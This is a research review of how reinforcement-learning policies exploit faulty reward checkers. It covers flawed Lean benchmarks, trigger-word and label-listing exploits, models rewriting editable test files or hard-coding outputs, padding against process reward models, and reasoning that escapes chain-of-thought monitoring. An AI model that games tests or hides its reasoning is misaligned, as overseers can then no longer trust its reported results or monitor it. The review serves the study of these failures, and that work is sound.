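Formal proofs avoid the problem of answer format because there is no final answer to extract or compare. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, regardless of which model wrote it or how unusual its style is.

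But somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check the translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Automatic tools produced 4,833 findings. Many are only warnings and some are duplicates across variants, but 398 came with a mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

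Some faults make a problem easier. One translation kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when equality holds. Other faults change the problem's meaning through Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 both equal 0 in the natural numbers. In one benchmark, an early translation had contradictory assumptions, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

A faulty theorem statement can also produce staleness. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, a weak policy may fail to prove it and correctly receive no reward. A stronger policy may prove the theorem from the contradiction and earn the reward without solving the intended problem. False positives of this kind would become more common as the policy improves. Unprovable statements are less harmful in training because no policy earns a reward on them, so they only waste computation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues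 studied benchmarks, not training runs, so how often either problem occurs during reinforcement learning is unknown.

The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let the search command "apply?" report success when the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

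Some systems automatically translate the policy's ordinary-language answers into formal statements and try to prove them, so a translation error can make the reward for any response wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite one such pipeline with a precision of 84.5%, well below the 99% or more that Huang and colleagues measured for simple answer matching in mathematics.

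## When does a model learn to exploit a fixed checker's mistakes?

A policy does not always learn to write the wrong responses that its checker accepts. Random checker errors give it no pattern to learn. In experiments with systematic errors, results have ranged from no measurable harm to models that answer almost nothing correctly.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of incorrect responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, purely by chance. A correct response then earns an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

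J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only differences in reward within the group affect the update. With a perfect checker, correct responses earn 1 more than incorrect ones. With this checker they earn 0.7 more on average, so the learning signal is 0.7 times as strong before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When J is 0, the checker accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often and the policy learns nothing from it, and when J is negative, incorrect responses earn more on average.

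*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this implies for a whole run. It models the policy as choosing among a few correct and incorrect ways of answering each prompt, and follows the average GRPO update. While J is positive, the probability of an incorrect answer falls towards zero, and noise affects only how fast it falls. If J is negative, incorrect answers come to dominate.

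They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for 1,410 steps while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The table gives accuracy on 594 held-out problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
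| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because J doesn't account for dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most responses are wrong, frequent false positives increase that standard deviation, which shrinks the gap in advantage between right and wrong responses. On a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the expected gap within groups of eight is about 0.75 with only the false negatives and 0.60 with only the false positives. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts the opposite order late in training, when most responses are right, but these runs never reached that stage.

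The runs made only two passes over the data, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. With a KL penalty, the same model predicts that they would not, because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point towards lower accuracy.

Other experiments also found that models can tolerate a lot of random noise, with exceptions. Gupta and Joshi cite runs in which Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they inverted the rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

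*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that noise mainly slowed learning. Gupta and Joshi report that, in that work, inverting up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than two points, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by three to five. They also cite runs by El Mansouri in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty but not GRPO's usual clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring the clipping recovered about six points.

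### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in the arithmetic experiments described earlier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO, adding a different error to the checker in each run. They measured true accuracy separately with a perfect checker. They set the difficulty so that both models would start near 20% accuracy and reach about 90% with correct rewards. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

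| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers containing a common LaTeX code | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
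| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delayed run, true accuracy lags behind normal learning but ends at a similar level, though OLMo's 80.0% fits this label only loosely. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stalls well below the level normal learning reaches, and in a collapse it falls.

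The word triggers imitate a weakness of some language-model judges, which accept a response because it contains a single stock phrase. Both words earn the same reward, but the run with "Certainly" stalled and the other collapsed. The model put "Certainly" at the start of its response and then did the arithmetic as before. Once every response contained the word, they all earned the reward and learning stopped.

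With "python", the model not only inserted the word but also wrote Python-like code and made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The reward reinforced this whole habit, which replaced the model's ability to do the sums.

Egashira and colleagues call the relevant property a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, computed from the correct rewards, of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these responses are better than average.

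They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. The outcome depended on both the conditional advantage and the starting frequency:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
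| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

With "reason step by" as the trigger, the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similarly harmful conditional advantage but started out rarer, and it faded before it could spread because correct answers without the phrase outcompeted it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rare and led to plateaus, because they tended to appear with correct answers.

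### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

In another test, Egashira and colleagues found that a stricter checker left models less accurate than the original did, especially OLMo. The original checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value, while the stricter one accepted them only on one side. The stricter checker therefore made a subset of the same mistakes and started with a lower false positive rate, but both checkers' rates rose to nearly 1. Accepting errors on only one side probably taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

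The same error can also be harmless to one policy and seriously damage another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most versions of the rule that accepts nearly right answers, while the two base models only stalled. It could already get close to the right answer, so under this rule it gained little extra reward from being exact.

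A trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false positive only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it. The checker always rewarded correct answers, so they earned more on average than the trigger did.

Rad and colleagues' model rules out these collapses, because a checker that makes only false positives has a J of 1 minus its false positive rate, which can never be negative. The model assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of passing. In the "python" runs, however, wrong responses with the trigger always passed and the others never did. Training therefore favoured those with the trigger, which made the average pass rate of wrong responses a poor guide to what would happen next.

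The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and OLMo3-32B. Occasional rewards from a perfect checker repaired the plateaus more easily than the collapses. These results all come from one arithmetic task with planted errors, and natural mistakes may be harder for a policy to find. For example, when the checker accepted wrong answers only within a certain range of response lengths, the models usually failed to exploit this fully, and learning only slowed.

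### What the reward alone does to accepted responses

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises it gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

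With a reward of 1 or 0, this multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. Accepted responses become more likely relative to rejected ones, but their odds relative to one another stay the same. If a wrong response was half as likely as a right one before training and the checker accepts both, it is still half as likely at the optimum.

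Whether this is harmless depends on how often the starting policy finds a correct answer. Suppose the policy writes a hack that the checker accepts 2% of the time on each of two invented prompts. It solves the easy prompt 30% of the time and the hard one 0.1% of the time. With β = 0.217, the factor is 100.

| | Correct | Hack | Rejected | Hack share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, before | 30.0% | 2.0% | 68.0% | 6% |
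| Easy prompt, at the optimum | 91.8% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 6% |
| Hard prompt, before | 0.1% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 95% |
| Hard prompt, at the optimum | 3.2% | 65.0% | 31.8% | 95% |

On the hard prompt, the hack rises from 2% of responses to 65%, although the filter doesn't favor hacks over correct solutions. The same loophole in the checker therefore causes far more trouble on prompts that the policy rarely solves without exploiting it.

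The filter also makes pooled statistics misleading. The mix of accepted responses on each prompt stays the same, but across the two prompts together, hacks rise from 12% of accepted responses to 43%, because the hard prompt supplies more of them after training. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that the policy had come to prefer hacking. Li and colleagues therefore measured hacking separately for each prompt.

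### Mistakes that work on many prompts

In practice, training takes gradient steps towards a higher reward, often with little or no KL penalty, and rarely reaches this optimum. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others.

Li and colleagues studied this effect in a small transformer with about 100,000 parameters. It answered each of the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 with one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. The checker accepted the right answer and some planted wrong ones. They varied the number of problems on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer, but kept the number of accepted wrong answers per problem constant, so counting the checker's mistakes would not have distinguished the versions.

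Before training, hacks made up 12.8% of accepted responses. When each planted wrong answer passed on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the hack share no longer depended on how many problems an answer passed on, so the shared weights were responsible.

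A simplified calculation explains the direction. Let V be the share of the policy's responses that the checker accepts, and let u be the share of prompts on which a certain wrong answer passes. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. If the policy writes it equally often on every prompt, and each update carries over equally to the others, the total push is

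u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

Training amplifies the wrong answer when u is larger than V and suppresses it when u is smaller. For example, a mistake that passes on half the prompts becomes more common when the policy's pass rate is 30% and less common when it is 80%. The formula does not include the checker's false positive rate.

A policy makes a given mistake more often on some prompts than on others, and a checker that rejects the mistake on a prompt has no effect if the policy never makes it there. The share of prompts where the checker rejects the mistake should therefore be weighted by how often the policy makes it on each one. Li and colleagues had first trained their model to make each mistake mainly on prompts where the checker accepted it, which weakened the suppression.

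The evidence that widely accepted mistakes end up more common than rarely accepted ones is stronger than the evidence that training amplifies them. The ordering held at every learning rate where training was stable. But the rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is within the margin of error, and the share fell slightly in the median run. At a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average. It rose by 66 points with GRPO in groups of eight. At the highest learning rates, even mistakes that passed on a single problem became more common.

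They also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted both kinds of mistake. One removed the wrong answer that passed everywhere, and the other removed an equal number of scattered ones. The first repair left the model more accurate than the second, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. The training reward stayed above 97% in every case, so the difference could not be seen from the reward.

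### Leaky tests that do little harm

Test suites for code contain naturally occurring mistakes. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while an extension called MBPP+ has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these problems, using either the MBPP or the MBPP+ tests as the reward. The comparison used five random seeds and 400 steps per run, and Zhang specified the main analysis in advance.

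With the weaker tests, the training reward was 8.4 points higher, but accuracy on held-out problems was only 0.2 points lower, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the drop. The policy was rewarded for wrong programs without getting measurably worse at programming. Wrongly accepted programs made up 14.5% of accepted responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter.

This figure overstates how often the code was wrong, because the larger suite also contains faulty tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs counted as wrongly accepted and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Training still reinforced some of the wrong code. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so only false positives received positive advantage.

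Even so, the policy doesn't seem to have learned a specific exploit. On the problem with the most persistent leak, all 55 definitely wrong programs differed from one another. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, as expected from the filter result. Zhang could also largely predict where rewards would leak during training by sampling 16 programs per problem beforehand (rank correlation 0.80).

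Two other small models gave similar results, and the share of false positives didn't grow in 800-step runs with either, though for one of them the test could easily have missed a slow rise. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger policy might still find mistakes to exploit.

### Logic puzzles where listing labels passes

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a checker mistake that policies did learn to exploit. Each task describes several trains and identifies the ones that travel east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and write it as a logic program. The checker runs the program and tests whether it labels the given trains correctly. A program that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

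To detect this, the team renamed the trains and ran the same program again, which fails if the program only lists names but still works if it states a real rule. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. In the run trained with the original checker, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's reward kept rising while the renaming check's reward levelled off, and the gap reached 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the run trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

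For the first half of the run, the faulty checker gave nearly the right rewards. It became stale when the policy began exploiting a loophole that had always been there. The contrast between the checkers is clear, but it comes from one training run for each.

Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 tasks. GPT-5-nano listed labels on 368 of them, including 184 of the 250 hardest, while GPT-5 did so on only four. Across all models, 458 of about 500 such answers came from the harder half of the tasks. They attribute the behaviour to RLVR because the models they believe were trained without it never listed labels. But OpenAI has not disclosed its rewards, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR never listed labels. A better comparison is between OLMo-3 32B, which never listed labels, and OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer and did so 13 times.

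### Tests that the policy can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models more power over the checker. The model must combine numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and it receives both a solution file and the file with the tests. It earns the reward if the tests pass, so it can succeed by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the tests to accept anything. The reward rule stays fixed, but one of its inputs is a file the model can edit.

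With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the loophole worked every time. Those six were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. All six started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. During training, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached 80% to 90%, and their true accuracy fell. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

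The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B copied the demonstrated method of rewriting the tests, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. Without the cheating examples in its fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

The models also cheated more on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, they could see only some of the tests. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards.

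*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment and also found that a policy trained only on the test result quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward, learned from demonstrations, kept cheating low even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

### What separates the harmful cases

One difference is how widely a trick works. A wrong program that passes MBPP's tests for one problem is useless on the next, whereas listing trains or rewriting the tests works on every task. Li and colleagues suggest that this explains the conflicting results, though nobody has yet measured the weighted share of accepting prompts in a large language model. Training length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Helff and colleagues' gap opened at about step 250 and Zhang found no growth in 800 steps, but their models and tasks differed too much to rule it out.

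Even if a checker widely accepts a trick, training can reinforce it only once it appears in the policy's samples. This probably explains why six of Khalifa and colleagues' models did not exploit a loophole that always worked, and why two of them began to after fewer than 200 examples. It remains unexplained why Llama-3.1-8B still did not exploit the loophole after the same examples.

How often the policy can earn rewards honestly also matters. Label lists appeared mostly on the hardest logic tasks, and o4-mini cheated in the puzzle environment when it could not find a solution. This pattern follows from the filter result, because most of the answers that pass on a hard prompt may be hacks. Developers often move to harder problems as a policy improves, so a checker that caused no trouble on the early problems can start rewarding mostly hacks, even if the policy is no more likely to try them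 than before.

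## Why do a process reward model's scores depend on the model it was trained on?

An answer checker gives no credit to a solution that goes wrong only in its last line. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so it can reward partial progress on problems that the policy rarely solves. It learns from solutions with a label on every step. Developers often use a language model to produce these labels, so the labels depend on what that model could do.

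### How each step gets its label

People can label the steps by hand, as Lightman and colleagues did in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) to produce PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to MATH problems with labeled steps. Hand labeling is slow and expensive, and the resulting data are unbalanced. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect.

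They argue that this imbalance leads PRMs to score anything plausible as correct. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgment, Qwen-PRM-7B recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. Human labels can't be the only cause, since Qwen's developers relied on automatic labels.

*Math-Shepherd* (2024) popularised the usual automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, which counts how many of K continuations from a step succeed. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two common versions of the label:

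soft label = (continuations that reach the correct answer) ÷ K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

Developers can also label a solution by its first error. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional datasets use every step of a correct solution but only the steps up to the first error in a wrong one. Human markers can find that error, or a program can search for it. Liu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which uses binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution, then searches the later steps if any continuation succeeds and the earlier steps if none does. Six rounds are enough for 64 steps. However, the search assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, because a recovery would make a wrong step look right.

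### The right score changes when the model improves

A soft label estimates a step's value for one model, and Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, note that this value may change as the policy does. The change can even reverse the order of two steps. In this invented example, the policy can take either of two valid steps to continue a solution:

| Next step | Old model finishes correctly | Stronger model finishes correctly |
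|---|---|---|
| Check all the cases one by one | 5 of 8 (0.625) | 6 of 8 (0.750) |
| Substitute a variable to simplify the equation | 2 of 8 (0.250) | 7 of 8 (0.875) |

The correct label for the substitution step has risen from 0.25 to 0.875. With only eight tries, the old label has a standard error of about 0.15, but the change is about four times that.

The order of the values has reversed, but a PRM trained on the old labels would still score checking cases higher, and so would discourage the method that now works better. If all the values had risen by the same amount, the stale labels would do little harm in GRPO, which only compares responses with one another.

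Hard labels also shift, because a model that is better at recovering from mistakes labels more wrong steps as correct. Suppose a step is wrong, and the old model recovers from it in 2% of continuations. With eight continuations, there is about a 15% chance that at least one succeeds and the step gets a label of 1. If a stronger model recovers 30% of the time, that chance is 94%.

Whether a step is logically correct doesn't depend on which model continues from it. Going from 2x = 6 to x = 4 is always an error. Xie and colleagues therefore consider Monte Carlo estimates a poor substitute for correctness labels. They had seven Qwen models label steps from PRM800K's test set by the hard rule, and the labels matched the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. When a language model filtered out successes that came from explicitly correcting the step,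 agreement rose to between 67% and 71%, so self-correction explains some of the mismatch, but most of it remained.

A value label can differ from a human marker's label without being wrong, because the marker judges whether a step is correct, while the value label measures progress. A correct step can be useless and still get full credit under a correctness label. Measuring progress is closer to what reinforcement learning needs.

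To measure how much the choice of labelling model matters, Yang and colleagues labelled the steps of the same 1,000 solutions with a Qwen model and a Llama model, both fine-tuned to write long chains of thought. The two models' hard labels matched on 79% of steps, and they matched less often on solutions with more steps.

The team also trained two PRMs on the same solutions from the Qwen model. One learned from Monte Carlo labels, which came from that model's own continuations, and the other from a language-model judge's verdicts on each step. Each PRM then picked the best of 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Switching to the judge's labels raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.6% on the Qwen model's solutions and from 43.6% to 51.8% on the Llama model's. The larger gain on the Llama model's solutions fits the idea that Monte Carlo labels transfer badly to another policy, although the weaker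 Llama model also had more room to improve.

### From step scores to one reward

A policy update needs to know how good a whole response was, or how good the rest of it was from a given step onwards. Researchers call this total the return. There are several ways to compute it from step scores, and they can rank responses differently. Here are three invented responses to one problem:

| Response | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Sum | Mean |
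|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| Correct after fixing a slip | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| Padded, with a wrong answer | nine steps at 0.8, then 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

The sum ranks the padded wrong answer far ahead because every step with a positive score adds to the total. A policy can raise the total by writing more steps without reasoning any better. The mean removes the direct reward for length, but the padding still offsets the bad ending, so the wrong response scores higher than the self-corrected one.

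Using the minimum step score favors responses with no suspicious steps. This makes sense for a short proof, where one false step invalidates the whole argument, but it ranks the self-corrected solution last. Longer correct responses are also more likely to score low. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one such error is 11% for a correct six-step solution and 70% for a correct 60-step solution. The PRM could therefore reject more correct responses during training simply because the policy writes longer ones, even if its accuracy per step stays the same.

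Yang and colleagues use only the last score when they select among solutions. This treats self-correction fairly, but it rewards a convincing ending regardless of how the response got there, and it gives up most of the detail a PRM was meant to provide.

Another approach, which underlies Gao, Chen and colleagues' method, is to reward the change in estimated value from one step to the next. If the value goes from 0.3 to 0.5, then to 0.2 and then to 0.9, the changes are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.7. Their sum is 0.6, the final value minus the first, so detours and padding add nothing to the total reward. However, the credit for each step still depends on which model the values describe.

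Agrawal and colleagues warn that a single overrated step can raise the score of a whole response. This can happen when the response's score is the sum or mean of its step scores, or when it is the last step's score and that step is overrated. Taking the minimum is less vulnerable, because overrating one step raises the minimum only if no other step has a low score.

### Long chains that backtrack

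Reinforcement learning also changes the text that a PRM has to score. A typical PRM was trained on short solutions that go straight to an answer. Reasoning models try an approach, reconsider it, abandon it and start again, as R1-Zero's growing use of "wait" suggests. In Yang and colleagues' study, solutions averaged about 2,300 tokens and 7 steps on GSM8K's school problems, but 12,900 tokens and 26 steps on the 2024 AIME competition.

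Labels that stop at the first error are a problem when a model backtracks, because the PRM gets no examples of a good recovery. To test the effect, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions that all ended in the correct answer, one without errors and one with mistakes that the model later corrected. They also tested three PRMs on the individual steps of 800 long solutions, using labels based on OpenAI's o1 and human markers.

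| PRM | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted | Precision on steps | Recall on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 0.86 | 0.38 |

Qwen's PRM seems to handle self-correction best, but this may be because it accepts nearly everything. More than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong, so using it in training would reinforce bad steps. The other two PRMs would discourage sound reasoning, since they rejected over 60% of correct steps.

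Backtracking may not be the only cause of the drop between the two sets, since models probably make more mistakes on harder problems. Every solution in both sets had a correct answer, so the comparison doesn't show how often the PRMs would accept a long solution with a wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues then trained their own PRM on long chains with two additional rules. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as right. On the same 800 solutions, this PRM had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.81. The problem therefore comes largely from the training data, and labelling text like the policy's current output can reduce it.

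The test that came closest to using a policy trained with reinforcement learning used solutions from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each of the 30 AIME problems, the PRMs chose among ten solutions, of which at most two were correct. Yang and colleagues' PRM picked a correct one on 15 or 16 problems, and the three older PRMs did so on 8 to 11. Changing how the text was divided into steps changed each PRM's result by at most one problem. But this test still compares kinds of text, and it doesn't follow one PRM across a policy's checkpoints during a training run.

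A PRM can be less accurate on harder problems even when the chains aren't long. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Xie and colleagues report that Math-Shepherd's PRM found it in 32% of the faulty solutions to GSM8K problems but in only 14% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. A PRM could therefore become less accurate if the policy moves on to harder problems as it improves.

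Some of a reward model's faults may also appear only when the format of the responses changes. Gao, Chen and colleagues trained several reward models on responses with explicitly tagged steps. Two of the models, built on Llama-3.2-1B, were almost equally good at choosing among new responses in that format, with average accuracies of 8.4% and 8.6%. On ProcessBench, which uses a different format, they scored 27.9 and 34.0. The two tests also measure different skills, so format may not explain the whole gap between the models, but a developer who had tested them only on the tagged format would have missed it.

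Reasoning models may backtrack less often than their frequent use of "wait" suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that their reflections mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely corrected it. Many late steps in a long chain therefore repeat earlier work, which adds to a summed reward but hardly changes the estimated value.

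A confirming step can also be wrong. In one solution that Yang and colleagues show, the model decides that an angle is 60°, doubts this, and then settles on 60° again. The angle is actually 120°, because its vertex lies on the 120° arc. The doubting step was the best of the three, but a PRM that has learned to distrust hesitation would probably score it lowest.

The reward can influence whether such steps appear. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), phrases such as "let's check" became steadily more common during training with a reward model that ties step scores to the final outcome, but barely increased with a standard PRM. The standard PRM may have discouraged checking, although the policy's accuracy also collapsed early in that run.

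### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A PRM can score only what the policy writes, and recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) gives figures from the research in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

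The main causes seem to lie outside reinforcement learning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this correlation. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes one at OpenAI that lets models think for longer before producing each token of their reasoning.

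None of these sources tested PRMs, but their findings suggest problems for both kinds of label. Suppose a policy solves a problem 90% of the time whatever steps it writes. The value is then 0.9 before the first step, so the steps can add at most 0.1 in total. A false step also has a value of 0.9, because the policy ignores it and still answers correctly at the same rate. With eight continuations, the false step's hard label is almost certain to be 1. Monte Carlo labels would then mostly measure how easy the problem is for the policy.

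Correctness labels would still apply to the written steps. But if the policy jumps from the problem to a late intermediate result, the PRM has to reconstruct the missing derivation or score the result by how plausible it looks. The written steps may also have little to do with how the policy reached its answer. A high score would then show that the policy can write a valid argument, which is useful to a reader, but it would give little information about which part of the policy's reasoning to reinforce.

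However, the hardest problems, where step scores are most useful, presumably still need written working. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but 凤凰网 reports that they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

Perplexity and architecture are largely settled before reinforcement learning starts, so the loss of visible steps should mostly appear when a developer reuses an old PRM with a new base model. But Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows, so a policy could get better at writing steps that its PRM scores highly during a single run.

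## What happens when a policy is trained against a frozen process reward model?

In most published experiments with a frozen PRM as the main or only reward, the policy learned to raise the PRM's scores without solving more problems. Several policies did so within 100 training steps. The exploits were mostly simple, such as padding a solution with extra steps or writing nothing that could be wrong.

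### Extra steps earn extra reward

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) tested whether adding a PRM improves on rewarding correct answers alone. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained on maths problems with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which, unlike GRPO, estimates advantages with a separate value model. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, based on eight continuations per step.

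With the answer reward alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass over the training data. The policy wrote more and more short steps, some eventually just a single word or an emoji. Because no score was negative, every extra step added to the total. In one solution, whose rewards totaled 146, the step "Step nothing" scored 0.13. At that score, about 40 steps were worth as much as a correct answer.

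The team proposed two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

Clip: reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0)

A step that scores above η earns nothing, so repeating good steps is pointless, while a weak step costs the policy something. Delta instead subtracts the next step's score:

Delta: reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1

The last two steps are exceptions. The last gets no PRM reward, because the answer reward covers it, and the one before it keeps its full score. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Their Delta rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Filler in the middle leaves this total unchanged because the intermediate scores cancel out. From any step before the last, the remaining PRM rewards add up to that step's score. The policy therefore still gets separate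 credit for each step but cannot increase that credit by writing more afterwards.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores | 11.2% (after one pass) |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

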